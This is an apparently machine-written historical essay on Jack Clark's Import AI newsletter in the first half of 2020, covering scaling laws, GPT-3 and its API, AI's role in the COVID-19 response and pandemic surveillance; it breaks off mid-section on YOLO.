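# Import AI, January to June 2020: scaling laws, COVID-19 and GPT-3

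## Jack Clark and the newsletter at the start of 2020

*Import AI* is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence by Jack Clark, a former technology reporter. In the first half of 2020, Clark was also policy director of OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory. During those months OpenAI published its paper on scaling laws, described the language model GPT-3 and opened its first commercial service, an API. The newsletter covered the whole field, and most of what Clark reported that spring came from outside OpenAI, including work by university groups and American and Chinese technology companies, and the occasional closure of a start-up. The issues are a week-by-week record of what one well-placed observer thought important just before large language models came to dominate the field.

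### What an issue contained

A typical issue had five to seven items, each on a new paper, dataset, product or event. Each item opened with a headline, often a joke, and a one-line teaser, followed by a few short paragraphs on who had done the work, how it worked and how well it scored. Under the words "Why this matters", Clark then gave an opinion or guessed at consequences. The item ended with a link to the source.

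In a typical item from *Import AI 190* (23 March 2020), Clark described Toronto-3D, a dataset from the University of Waterloo, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Jimei University. The researchers scanned one kilometre of Avenue Road in Toronto with a mobile laser scanner and recorded about 78 million points in three-dimensional space. Each point has one of eight labels: road, road marking, natural, building, utility line, car, fence or unclassified. A program trained on such data should be able to distinguish objects such as cars and fences in scans of a new street.

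The researchers tried six existing deep-learning systems, which labelled around 90% of the points correctly overall. On fences the scores fell to between 10% and 20%, on cars most were around 50%, and several systems scored zero on road markings. Overall accuracy was still high because it counts points, and a street has far more road surface and wall than painted line. The researchers' own system averaged about 91%, which Clark called promising but some way short of what most real uses would need. He ended by commenting that datasets like this will help machines understand their surroundings, and that he also expected artists to use the data to make distorted versions of reality.

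Clark sometimes tried the software the newsletter covered. In *Import AI 196*, for example, Clark fed three papers to a new summarizing tool from the Allen Institute for AI and found only the last result of much use. Usually, though, Clark passed on the researchers' own figures within days or weeks. Those figures are good evidence of what people in the field were reporting in 2020, but weaker evidence that the results held up.

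Most issues also had a policy section by a second writer, Matthew van der Merwe, with a standing note from Clark that he had lightly edited it. Issues 184, 190, 191 and 200 did not include the section. The opinions in it are van der Merwe's except where Clark adds a comment. In February, in *Import AI 185*, van der Merwe reported a White House budget proposal that doubled civilian research spending on AI and quantum computing while cutting total research spending by 9%. Clark added a bracketed objection that AI would draw more and more on other disciplines, so cutting their funding was a poor way to help it.

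Each issue closed with "Tech Tales", a very short science fiction story followed by a list of its inspirations. In one January story, a fire alarm becomes conscious and rings to announce it, then learns to keep quiet after a man with a screwdriver visits. The stories let Clark raise possibilities that the news items had no room for, but they are not forecasts.

Readership figures for 2020 are hard to find. bigkidlab's *Newsletters* reproduces a blurb by Clark that mentions more than ten thousand experts, but the blurb also mentions Anthropic, which did not exist in the spring of 2020, so it was written later. Some readers were attentive. When Clark asked for help finding the paper behind AnimeGAN, a program that turns photographs into cartoons, several people sent him the link, and he thanked them a week later in *Import AI 191*.

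### Clark's career and conflict of interest

Clark came to AI through journalism. In a short autobiography, Clark claims to have been the world's only distributed-systems reporter, at the technology site The Register, and then its only neural-network reporter, at Bloomberg. OpenAI hired Clark as "Strategy and Communications Director". Clark told readers that the job came down to explaining AI to the world, including journalists, researchers and regulators. The newsletter would continue in Clark's spare time.

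Clark's title at OpenAI changed at some point, but some outside sources kept using the old one. Fortune's *My Predictions For Artificial Intelligence in 2020* (2020) calls Clark a policy director in January, while the Gradient Dissent podcast episode *Building trustworthy AI systems and combating potential malicious use* (2020) still used the older title in April. Clark had left OpenAI by the start of 2021. Gwern's *January 2021 News* (2021) lists Clark among a group of departures that included Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, most of them bound for a new organisation that had not yet announced its name. That organisation was Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. Clark is a co-founder and still writes *Import AI*.

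In 2020 Clark was reporting on a field that Clark's employer was helping to shape, and some of the newsletter's readers were people Clark's job was to persuade. Clark also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, which had 31 authors, and the AI Index, Stanford's annual collection of statistics on the field.

Clark disclosed ties to OpenAI informally. When van der Merwe mentioned a collection of essays on AI governance in *Import AI 197*, Clark added in brackets that the contributors included Clark and some OpenAI colleagues. Elsewhere Clark added no such note, such as when comparing OpenAI's way of releasing models with those of Microsoft, NVIDIA and Google in *Import AI 183*, or when crediting the scaling-laws paper to OpenAI, in the same neutral tone, in *Import AI 201*. Regular readers presumably knew that Clark worked at OpenAI.

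These issues show little sign of the obvious risk, that Clark would use the newsletter to promote OpenAI, Clark's employer. Van der Merwe, not Clark, wrote up OpenAI's May study of how fast algorithms were becoming more efficient, as well as the June item on GPT-3. Clark may have handed over stories about OpenAI on purpose, or it may have been chance. Either way, readers missed out, because Clark knew OpenAI's work from the inside but said little about it when it mattered most.

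But the job also taught Clark things that a reporter would have found harder to learn. In March, Starsky Robotics, which had tried to automate lorries, shut down and blamed the rising cost of each further improvement in its AI. Clark recalled predicting in 2015 that his household would not need a normal car in five years or so. He learned he was wrong by watching OpenAI's robotics team spend years getting trained robots to do anything interesting in the real world.

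### Some terms, and the release of GPT-2

Clark wrote for readers who already knew the technical vocabulary. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text, and it can generate text by repeatedly adding its prediction to the end. Its size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the values it adjusts during training. Meena, a Google chatbot that Clark covered in February 2020, had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 341 gigabytes of social-media conversation. In that issue's "Tech Tales" story, a billionaire buying a lost model from the early internet identifies it only by its size, asking "The 14 billion?"

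Loss measures how badly a model predicts. Take a text of N pieces, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that the model gave to each piece before seeing it. Then:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. If the probability is one in a hundred, the loss is 4.61. Training repeatedly nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

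A contest that Clark covered in March gives one reason to care about this quantity. The Hutter Prize offers €500,000 for compressing the first gigabyte of Wikipedia. To beat the record, an entrant's compressed file and compression program had to total less than 116,673,681 bytes, or a little under one bit per character. Good prediction makes files smaller because an encoder needs few bits for text it has assigned a high probability. Marcus Hutter, the prize's founder, thinks that predicting human knowledge this well takes something like intelligence.

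Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. In the policy section of *Import AI 199* (Clark, 2020), van der Merwe cited an OpenAI finding that the compute used for training in the most advanced experiments had grown more than a hundred-thousandfold in five years. Running a finished model had usually been cheap, but in *Import AI 184* Clark passed on a warning that this was changing, because models like OpenAI's GPT-2 took up gigabytes, needed a lot of memory and kept expensive processors busy for every answer. Clark wondered which applications would still make economic sense.

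A benchmark is a fixed test that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. XTREME, which Clark also wrote about in March, has nine language tasks across 40 languages. Its training data is only in English, so it tests whether a system can apply what it has learned to other languages. Existing systems fell short of human performance on the tasks, but its makers designed them so that a researcher with a single graphics chip could train on any of them in under a day. Clark saw the benchmark as a sign of progress, since models had begun to max out the older, narrower tests.

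GPT-2 was also why people in 2020 were arguing about how to publish language models. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019, according to Gwern's day count, but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. Over the next nine months, OpenAI released increasingly large versions, ending with the complete 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. It called this a staged release and published research on misinformation and bias during the process. A year after the announcement, Clark could point to several companies with their own release policies. Microsoft had released a chatbot without the interface for talking to it, NVIDIA had mentioned large models without releasing any part of them, and Google was withholding Meena while it weighed the risks.

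### The half-year in dates

The issues are numbered 179 to 203, so 25 came out in 26 weeks. None came out in the week beginning 1 June, just after the GPT-3 paper appeared.

- January: *Import AI 179* on the 6th, issue 180 on the 13th, issue 181 on the 20th, issue 182 on the 27th. OpenAI researchers published the scaling-laws paper on the 23rd.
- February: issue 183 on the 3rd, with Clark's first coronavirus item of those weeks, issue 184 on the 10th, issue 185 on the 17th.
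- March: issue 187 on the 2nd, a short one because Clark had been at the OECD in Paris, issue 188 on the 9th, issue 190 on the 23rd, issue 191 on the 30th. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on the 11th.
- April: issue 193 on the 14th, issue 194 on the 20th.
- May: issue 196 on the 4th, issue 197 on the 11th, issue 198 on the 18th, issue 199 on the 25th. OpenAI published its efficiency study on the 5th and the GPT-3 paper on the 28th.
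- June: issue 200 on the 8th, issue 201 on the 16th, issue 202 on the 22nd, issue 203 on the 29th. OpenAI opened its API on the 11th.

Judging by their numbers, issues 186, 189, 192 and 195 came out in the weeks of 24 February, 16 March, 6 April and 27 April. Clark (2020) began the second half of the year with a shortened issue, *Import AI 204*, on 7 July. He explained that the pandemic had somehow left less time for writing even though nobody was commuting.

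### Three recurring views

Three opinions recur in these issues. The first is that AI is changing from a craft into a capital-intensive industry. In *Import AI 182*, Clark expected this change to redistribute power much as the first industrial revolution had. The second is that AI's spread is hard to control. Clark concluded this from YOLO, an object-detection program that other developers kept improving after its creator gave up the research over concerns about military uses and privacy. The third is that society needs better ways to measure AI's progress, and Clark saw the newsletter as a contribution to that work.

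## Scaling laws, GPT-3 and the case for larger models

### AI as an industry

Clark had been using the phrase "the Industrialization of AI" since issue 115, and he explained it in issue 182, on 27 January. He cited software as evidence that AI was ceasing to be a craft. Lone developers and graduate students had written early packages for building neural networks, such as Theano and Lasagne, but companies made the newer ones, TensorFlow and PyTorch. Spending on data and compute was also rising, which favoured whoever had capital. Clark complained that chief executives who liked to call AI a "fourth industrial revolution" left out the inequality that industrial revolutions bring, and he asked who would win and lose this time.

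The theme returned in items about cost, such as issue 184's warning about how much it took just to run GPT-2. In February, Clark (2020) described in *Import AI 186* Amazon's smaller versions of the Transformer, the network design behind GPT-2. One version was about 70% smaller than the full model, but its score on a standard test of prediction worsened from 103.72 to 110.92 (lower is better). Clark argued that if AI was industrializing, people should track efficiency as well as the best scores, because efficiency affects which systems are worth deploying. In May, after the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC agreed to build a $12 billion plant in the United States, he wondered whether compute might matter to countries in this century as much as oil had in the last.

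Clark was more cautious about whether large models would be worth the money than about who could afford them.

### Meena and "curve-fitting"

Sceptics often call deep learning "curve-fitting", meaning that training only adjusts a flexible formula until it closely matches the data. In issue 183 Clark asked whether curve-fitting could produce good conversation, using the example of Google's Meena, which had learned to talk without hand-written rules. The transcripts included a passable pun about horses going to "Hayvard".

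Google had crowd workers judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to what had just been said. It asked about specificity because a reply like "I don't know" makes sense almost anywhere. Google averaged the two percentages to get a score it called the Sensibleness and Specificity Average. Meena's best version scored 79%, compared with 86% for an average human. Clark reported scores of 51% for Microsoft's DialoGPT and 44% for Cleverbot, an older chatbot.

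Google's paper, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), reports that the plain model scored 72%, and that a filter and a better way of choosing replies raised this to 79%. The paper also compared several versions of the model and found that people gave higher ratings to those with lower loss. That was a reason to care about loss, although the ratings did not measure whether the replies were true.

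Clark called the approach deliberately naive and the systems it produced superficially capable, and left open whether it could ever reach human-grade conversation. Two weeks later, in issue 185, he was more positive about neural networks that scientists had trained to imitate ten scientific simulators, some of them at hundreds of millions to billions of times the original speed. He wrote that if deep learning is basically curve-fitting, results like this show how useful curve-fitting is.

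### The scaling-laws paper

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI had by then published a much more systematic answer, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained many Transformers on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, varying the compute, the model size (from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters) and the dataset size (from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads). They also varied the networks' shape, but with the total number of parameters fixed, deep narrow networks and shallow wide ones differed by only a few per cent in loss.

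Size mattered a good deal more, and in a regular way:

L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (excluding those that encode the vocabulary), and Nc is a constant, about 8.8 × 10^13. The formula applies when data is plentiful and training continues until the loss stops falling. Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. This 5% reduction is small, but the researchers saw no sign that the next doubling would produce a smaller one.

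Increasing a model's size from 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2, to 175 billion multiplies the predicted loss by (1.5/175)^0.076, or about 0.70, if data is not the limit. The loss therefore falls by about 30%, from about 2.30 to 1.60. A model with a loss of 2.30 typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten, and a model with a loss of 1.60 gives it one in five. The scaling law does not predict which tasks the larger model will be able to do.

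The paper also advised developers with ten times the compute to make their model more than five times larger, train it on less than twice as much text, and stop well before the loss levelled off. Large models learned more from each token, so a large model stopped early beat a small one trained to the end with the same compute.

Hugging Face, a start-up that distributes language models, turned this into practical guidance in *How Big Should My Language Model Be?* (2020). In issue 201, Clark relayed the guide's points that big models are surprisingly efficient and that choosing the right size lowers the cost of training. He was more interested in its practical tone, which he took as a sign that the field was maturing. He recalled that a breakthrough on the ImageNet benchmark in 2012 had led to a wave of computer vision applications, and rightly suggested that language might now be going the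 same way.

### The 2022 correction

Developers who followed OpenAI's advice made their models too big for the amount of text they used. Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind showed this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They found that a model with twice as many parameters should be trained on twice as much text.

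They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run. The OpenAI team had used the same schedule for runs of every length, so losses measured partway through a run were higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached. This made training on less data look worse than it was and biased the fitted trend towards larger models.

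The DeepMind team also fitted a formula with a separate term for data, D, measured in tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is a floor, since no model can predict text perfectly. With GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the size term is about 0.06 and the data term 0.25. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues re-analysed the fit in 2024 and got different constants, but the data term is still larger with theirs. By this account, GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

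DeepMind tested the idea by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training used the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which was four times larger, but Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60%. It also beat GPT-3 on most of the tests given to both models. Loss still fell predictably with scale, as Kaplan's team had found, but their advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data was wrong.

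### GPT-3

On 28 May 2020 OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the largest test yet of the scaling laws. Brown, Mann and colleagues described eight models, the largest of which, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters. That was ten times more than any earlier language model, excluding designs that use only part of the network at a time. About 60% of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that the team filtered from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. The rest came from pages linked on Reddit, two collections of books and English-language Wikipedia. Across the eight models, loss continued to fall roughly as the scaling laws predicted.

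The paper's main subject was few-shot learning. Until then, developers had usually trained a general model further on thousands of labelled examples of one task, which gave them a separate model for each task. With GPT-3, the researchers wrote between ten and a hundred solved examples into the prompt, added an unsolved one, and let the model continue the text, without changing its parameters. The number of examples depended on how many fitted into the 2,048 tokens the model could read at once.

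| Task | GPT-3, few-shot | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 86.4% | 68.0%, previous best |
| Trivia questions, with nothing to look up (TriviaQA) | 71.2% | 68.0%, a system that could search documents |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 100% | about half right for the 13-billion-parameter version |
| Adding five-digit numbers | 9.3% | |
| Judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences (WiC) | 49.4% | 50% by guessing |

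The arithmetic results are odd because loss fell smoothly from one model to the next, but the second-largest model solved only about half of the two-digit problems and the largest solved nearly all of them. To check whether GPT-3 had memorized the answers, the researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems and found only 17. GPT-3 failed the word-sense test, doing no better than guessing.

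Some of the benchmark scores also need care because a bug kept the team from removing all the test questions from the training text. Retraining would have cost too much, so they rescored GPT-3 on the questions that had not leaked and found little difference on most tests.

Brown and colleagues also asked people to distinguish short news articles written by GPT-3 from those written by humans. They were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance, though they spotted 86% of the articles from a deliberately bad model. The paper listed misinformation, spam, phishing and fraudulent essays among the likely misuses. It also reported bias. For 83% of the 388 occupations tested, the model was more likely to follow the occupation with a word for a man than a word for a woman. Its text about Black people was consistently more negative in tone than its text about most other racial groups, and it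 used words such as "terrorism" more often alongside Islam than alongside other religions.

### The API and who could use it

OpenAI opened its API two weeks later, on 11 June. Customers sent text to GPT-3 and got a continuation back, while the weights, the model's parameter values, stayed on OpenAI's computers. The company's announcement, *OpenAI API* (2020), gave three reasons for this arrangement. Revenue would help to pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it for purposes such as harassment, spam or radicalization. OpenAI had been unable to withdraw GPT-2 after its staged release ended with the full model made public.

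At first a few vetted organisations had access, and others had to apply. Casetext used the model to search legal research, MessageBird used it for customer service and Quizlet used it for study materials, according to a Bloomberg list quoted in *#42* of the AI newsletter Dynamically Typed. The Batch's *GPT-3 Gone Wild, Covid Tech Roundup, AI for Sushi* reported that early testers were producing business memos, blog posts and computer code, and that a paid version was about two months away. The programmer Simon Willison (2020) noted that the service was still invitation-only in mid-July.

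Dynamically Typed approved of the slow start, because critics had already raised the problem of bias. It quoted a tweet by Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and NVIDIA, who said GPT-2 had "produced shockingly racist and sexist paragraphs" without anyone picking out the worst ones. OpenAI's own tests had just found bias in GPT-3 as well.

Like others at the time, VentureBeat asked in *The promise and shortcomings of OpenAI's GPT-3* why OpenAI seemed less worried about sharing GPT-3 than it had been about the much smaller GPT-2. It pointed out that the paper's timing suited OpenAI's business plan. The API partly explains the change, because it let OpenAI monitor and refuse users, which it could not do with GPT-2. But keeping the weights private also protected a product. Safety and revenue favoured the same arrangement, so the launch is poor evidence of which weighed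 more. Either way, the launch fits what Clark had described in January, since a company with a great deal of capital had built something few others could and was preparing to rent it out.

### When the newsletter covered it

The newsletter was slow to cover this work. The scaling-laws paper came out on 23 January, but issues 182 to 187, 190 and 198 to 200 do not mention it. Clark cited it in brackets in issue 201, on 16 June, as the research behind Hugging Face's advice.

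Import AI first mentioned GPT-3 and its API in issue 203, on 29 June, 32 days after the paper appeared and 18 days after the API opened. The paper had come out three days after issue 199, but Clark filled issue 200 with satellite images, drone racing and faulty solar panels, and issues 201 and 202 didn't mention the model or the API either. Van der Merwe wrote the item in issue 203, about how Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who also published a monthly newsletter, had been using the API to write stories and parodies. Van der Merwe especially liked a set of Harry Potter pastiches. Given a prompt for a parody in the style of Hemingway, GPT-3 had also produced versions in the styles of Arthur Conan Doyle, Ingmar Bergman and P. G. Wodehouse.

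Clark first wrote about GPT-3 in issue 204, on 7 July, again through Gwern's experiments. He picked out some of the poetry and a charming continuation of Dr. Seuss. Neither item included the model's size, its benchmark scores or the risks listed in the paper. The issues contain no explanation for the delay.

Other newsletters were quicker than *Import AI*, whose June issues did not give GPT-3's size. In a long section of *May 2020 News* (2020), Gwern attributed GPT-3's ability to learn from examples to scale and asked what further scaling would lead to. By *July 2020 News* (2020), Gwern had considerably expanded this into an essay on the "scaling hypothesis", the idea that simple networks become more capable mostly by growing. Rohin Shah's weekly Alignment Newsletter, written for AI safety researchers, summarized the scaling-laws paper on 19 February and the GPT-3 paper on 3 June.

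### The case against relying on scale

In issue 187 Clark summarized *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cited GPT-2's mistakes to argue that bigger datasets and more compute would not produce robust intelligence. Marcus wanted systems that combined learning with explicit rules, started out with some knowledge of time, space and causality, and could reason beyond the data in front of them. Clark welcomed the dissent but added that large-scale pre-training might supply much of that starting knowledge, though he admitted that the approach only "kind of" worked at the time.

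Starsky Robotics, the lorry company that had blamed its closure on the exponentially rising cost of each improvement, estimated that going from a system that sometimes works to one that is statistically reliable would take 10 to 1,000 times more work. A commenter on the forum Hacker News blamed Starsky's own badly labelled images. Clark did not think this mattered much, because other companies had similar complaints and self-driving cars had generally failed to appear. He said his own prediction had failed because he was distracted by flashy new capabilities and thought too little about how robust they were.

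Starsky's complaint resembles what the scaling laws predict. By the formula above, halving a model's loss through size alone takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. The same paper's formula for compute has an exponent of 0.050, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The optimists, too, expected each improvement to require far more resources than the last. But a partial improvement is worth more in some uses than in others. The developer Max Woolf, whom Willison quoted in July, found 30–40% of GPT-3's joke tweets usable, up from 5–10% with GPT-2. That is a big help to someone who can throw away the rest, but Woolf thought it useless for a product that had to work unsupervised, and mistakes are much more serious in a driverless lorry than in a joke generator.

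On language, the optimists have mostly been right. Later models can do the arithmetic that GPT-3 got wrong, as well as far harder mathematics, and Clark's remark about pre-training now looks more accurate than Marcus's doubts. But size explains only part of the improvement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human ratings to those of the much larger GPT-3. Current systems also use calculators and other rule-based programs, which gives Marcus some support, although he had proposed building such tools in and the networks instead learned to use them.

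Starsky's forecast that fully self-driving vehicles were five or ten years away was a good one. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix within months, but lorries took longer. Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, then put a human observer back in the driver's seat within weeks at the request of the lorry's manufacturer. Clark was optimistic again much sooner. In issue 203, three months after admitting his mistake, he said the Chinese taxi firm Didi's plan for a million self-driving vehicles by 2030 was realistic, at least compared with Tesla's promise of a million by mid-2020.

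## The pandemic, surveillance and the limits of restraint

### Drones over a mah-jong game

Clark's first coronavirus item was about policing. In issue 183, on 3 February, Clark relayed a story from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, about officials in Chengdu who had caught people playing mah-jong in public, which was banned during the epidemic. An official watching a drone's video used a microphone to order the players to stop and leave. When a child looked up at the drone, the official told the child to look away and ask their father to go home. The newspaper called this a creative use of drones in its headline, and Clark's teaser was "sTaY hEaLtHy CiTiZeN!"

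Clark called the episode a neat illustration of technology being "omni-use", meaning that it serves good and harmful ends equally well. The older term "dual-use" usually refers to things with both civilian and military uses. Clark's broader term fits Chengdu better, because the same local officials could use the drone to slow an epidemic one week and break up a protest the next, without changing its camera or microphone. But the term also covers telephones and vans, so it doesn't help identify which technologies deserve the most worry. A better guide is how easily someone can switch from the good use to the bad one, which takes almost no effort with the drone. Clark wondered whether the outbreak would make this kind of surveillance normal in China.

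After that, the pandemic came up only now and then. In March, Clark covered protein predictions and a collection of research papers; in April, a tool for monitoring social distancing; and in May, a fleet of drones and, briefly, robots in shops. Issues 191, 193, 197, 201 and 202 had no news item about the pandemic.

### Hopes for AI

Clark was hopeful as well as worried. In *Import AI 189* (Clark, 2020), on 17 March, he described a future he had always wanted, in which a crisis appears and giant computers start producing scraps of insight that help people deal with it. He was responding to DeepMind's use of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, to predict the structures of several little-studied proteins linked to the virus. Nobody had checked the published predictions by experiment, and DeepMind offered them only as a source of hypotheses.

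A week later, in issue 190, Clark asked readers who worked in AI to help with CORD-19, a machine-readable collection of 29,000 articles about coronaviruses. The Allen Institute for AI, Microsoft, the National Library of Medicine and others had compiled it at the White House's request. Researchers could download the articles and attempt a list of tasks on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. Under "Why this matters", Clark wrote only "Hopefully obvious!" CSET, the Georgetown University centre that coordinated the release, soon reported that researchers had begun submitting findings. By 28 April the collection held about 50,000 papers, according to *How A.I. may make sense of 50,000 coronavirus research papers* (Vanian, 2020).

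The same issue ended with "How It Looks And How It Will Be", a story set that month about how the pandemic would look to something that could combine every sensor and data feed on Earth. This observer would detect people asking search engines about death rates, cleaner air over cities, falling stock markets and cows on the roads, but it would miss much of the kindness between people. Clark used the story's list of inspirations to tell readers to stay safe and that they would get through this.

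Other newsletters made a fuller case for AI. Skynet Today's *Last Week in AI News #56* said AI was no magical cure-all, but described a Carnegie Mellon team that was adapting its successful flu forecasts to COVID-19 for the CDC, the American public health agency. It also described small driverless vehicles from the start-up Neolix that delivered medical supplies and sprayed disinfectant on streets. The Batch's *AI Versus Coronavirus, Quantum Neural Networks, Workers Prepare for Job Losses* expected AI to speed up the search for drugs and vaccines, because programs can model millions of molecules and pick out the promising ones, but warned that this would take time. It also noted that at least one Chinese doctor had raised the alarm before the AI systems that monitor for outbreaks.

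### What AI contributed

CORD-19 grew to more than a million papers by its last release in June 2022. Its clearest benefit was better search. Between April and July 2020, the US standards agency NIST and its partners ran TREC-COVID, a contest in which 92 teams built search engines for the collection and tested them on 50 topics. People with biomedical training judged whether the papers returned were relevant, and researchers still use the results to test search engines. This contribution was real but modest compared with what the White House had asked for. The drugs that reduced COVID-19 deaths reached trials by other routes.

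One of those routes did involve AI. BenevolentAI, a London company, had a database of links between drugs, proteins and diseases, many of them extracted from published papers by software. Its researchers searched it for approved drugs that might keep the virus out of lung cells and settled on baricitinib, an arthritis treatment. Peter Richardson, Ivan Griffin and colleagues proposed the drug in early February, before CORD-19 existed, in *Baricitinib as Potential Treatment for 2019-nCoV Acute Respiratory Disease* (2020). The British RECOVERY trial later tested it on 8,156 hospital patients, most of whom were already getting other treatments. Within 28 days, 12% of those given baricitinib had died, compared with 14% of the rest. This is the best evidence for the optimists, though people chose what to search for and it took a large ordinary trial to show that the drug helped.

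Diagnosis went much worse. Many teams trained programs to recognize COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans, and often reported very high accuracy. Michael Roberts, Derek Driggs and colleagues reviewed this work in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Using Machine Learning to Detect and Prognosticate for COVID-19 Using Chest Radiographs and CT Scans* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2021). They found 2,212 papers and preprints from 1 January to 3 October 2020. A first screening left 415, and a check on quality and documentation left 62, none of which described a model fit for use with patients.

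The reviewers traced many of the failures to data. Some teams took their COVID-19 scans from adults and their comparison scans from a public collection of children aged one to five. A program can score well on such a set by learning to distinguish children from adults. Other teams used public datasets assembled from older ones and renamed, so the same image could appear in both the training and test data. High scores in these papers are therefore weak evidence of how well a program would work in a new hospital.

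Broader reviews were only slightly more favorable. By early 2021, Laure Wynants, Ben Van Calster and colleagues had examined 232 models in *Prediction Models for Diagnosis and Prognosis of Covid-19* and considered two promising. One was the 4C Mortality Score, which a doctor can calculate without any AI by adding up points for eight facts about a patient, such as age and oxygen level.

Forecasting did better over short periods. Estee Cramer, Evan Ray and colleagues (2022) compared forecasts of American deaths in *Evaluation of Individual and Ensemble Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality in the United States*. About two-thirds of the models beat a naive baseline, and a combination of all the eligible forecasts was more consistently accurate than any single model. Errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times larger than errors one week ahead. Many of these models used conventional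 epidemiology or statistics, so the results can't be credited entirely to AI.

Clark's view in August was close to what these studies later found. He wrote in *Import AI 209* that AI systems could not yet take in computing power and return correct answers "seamlessly". He was still optimistic about AlphaFold, because an experiment had confirmed several features of one prediction that had surprised even DeepMind.

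### Would emergency surveillance become normal?

Clark's worry about surveillance grew over the spring. In issue 194, on 20 April, Clark covered a tool from Landing AI, a start-up founded by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. The tool analysed workplace video, marked people in red when they stood too close together, and could issue an alert. Clark accepted that it could help against the virus but called the technology "a boon to tyrants", under a teaser about dystopias becoming desirable.

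Two weeks later, in issue 196, Clark reported that Skylark Labs was using drones in Punjab, India, to detect people who were not social distancing. He recognized the founder's work, which Import AI had covered in 2017 (identifying people in masks) and 2018 (spotting violence in crowds from drones). Many readers had found the masks paper disturbing, and Clark observed that such research still finds eager customers. The item relied on a company video, so it shows that there was a market but not that the drones worked well.

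Others shared the concern that spring. Lashinsky and Pressman (2020) headlined their article *More surveillance, not less, will be the new normal*, and recalled that a year earlier American politicians and technology companies had seemed ready to agree on national privacy rules. Digital Watch (2020) reported fears that contact-tracing apps, which warn people who have been near an infected person, would lead to mass surveillance. In Memex's *Sunday 12 April, 2020* (2020), the columnist John Naughton agreed that totalitarian leaders would love the technology, but argued that it need not be a nightmare and seemed to be helping democracies such as South Korea and Taiwan.

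In October, in issue 218, Clark predicted that by 2025 people would look back and see that the pandemic had led to the rapid development and deployment of surveillance technology. A city in Indiana was considering facial recognition to help trace infections, and Clark thought it hardly mattered whether that reason was genuine. He called the plan only slight evidence for his prediction.

The deployment was certainly rapid, and most of the systems built specifically for COVID-19 did not last.

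| System | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Norway's first tracing app | Halted in June 2020 after the data protection regulator objected |
| Israel's phone tracking by its security service | Restricted by the Supreme Court in March 2021; briefly revived that winter |
| China's national travel code | Shut down in December 2022; many local health codes followed |
| Singapore's TraceTogether | Wound down in February 2023 and nearly all data deleted |
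| The NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales | Closed in April 2023 |
| India's Aarogya Setu | Tracing switched off; the app kept as a general health service |

Some governments misused these systems before closing them. Singapore promised to use TraceTogether data only for tracing infections, then admitted in January 2021 that police could get it for criminal investigations. In June 2022 officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou turned the health codes of more than 1,300 people red to stop them protesting about frozen bank deposits. Garance Burke, Josef Federman and colleagues at the Associated Press found further cases in India, Israel and Australia in *Police Seize on COVID-19 Tech to Expand Global Surveillance* (2022).

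General-purpose equipment and habits outlasted the apps. During an outbreak of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, in the summer of 2025, officials in the Chinese city of Foshan used drones to look for standing water and had pharmacies record the names of people buying fever medicine. These measures make Clark's February 2020 question about drones in China look perceptive.

But surveillance also spread for reasons unrelated to the virus. In August 2025 the British government announced ten more vans with live facial recognition to help police find suspects. That also goes against an invented 2025 headline in Clark's issue 202 story, in which sales of computer vision fall in democracies. In July 2020 Clark described a Shanghai team that had analysed camera footage from about 100,000 lifts for signs of drug dealing, prostitution or overcrowded flats. The analysis flagged 643 outliers, including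 what looked like a catering business in an apartment.

Clark was right about the speed of deployment and the risk of misuse. The stronger fear, that emergency systems would stay in place after the pandemic, was mostly wrong for tracing apps. It has more support for cameras and drones, though the pandemic's influence there is hard to separate from growth that was already under way.

### YOLO and the case for inevitability

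The lift system disturbed Clark because it was so ordinary. Engineers had built it partly from open-source components that anyone could download. That raises the question of whether developers who dislike such uses can do anything about them. Clark's main example was the object-detection program YOLO.

Some earlier detectors picked out about two thousand regions of an image and classified each one separately. YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", passes the whole image through a network once and predicts all the boxes and labels together, which makes it fast enough for live video. Its creator, Joseph Redmon, developed three versions. When he released the third in 2018, he predicted that advertisers and militaries would use it. In early 2020 he explained that he had loved the work, but that his concerns about its uses "eventually became impossible to ignore".

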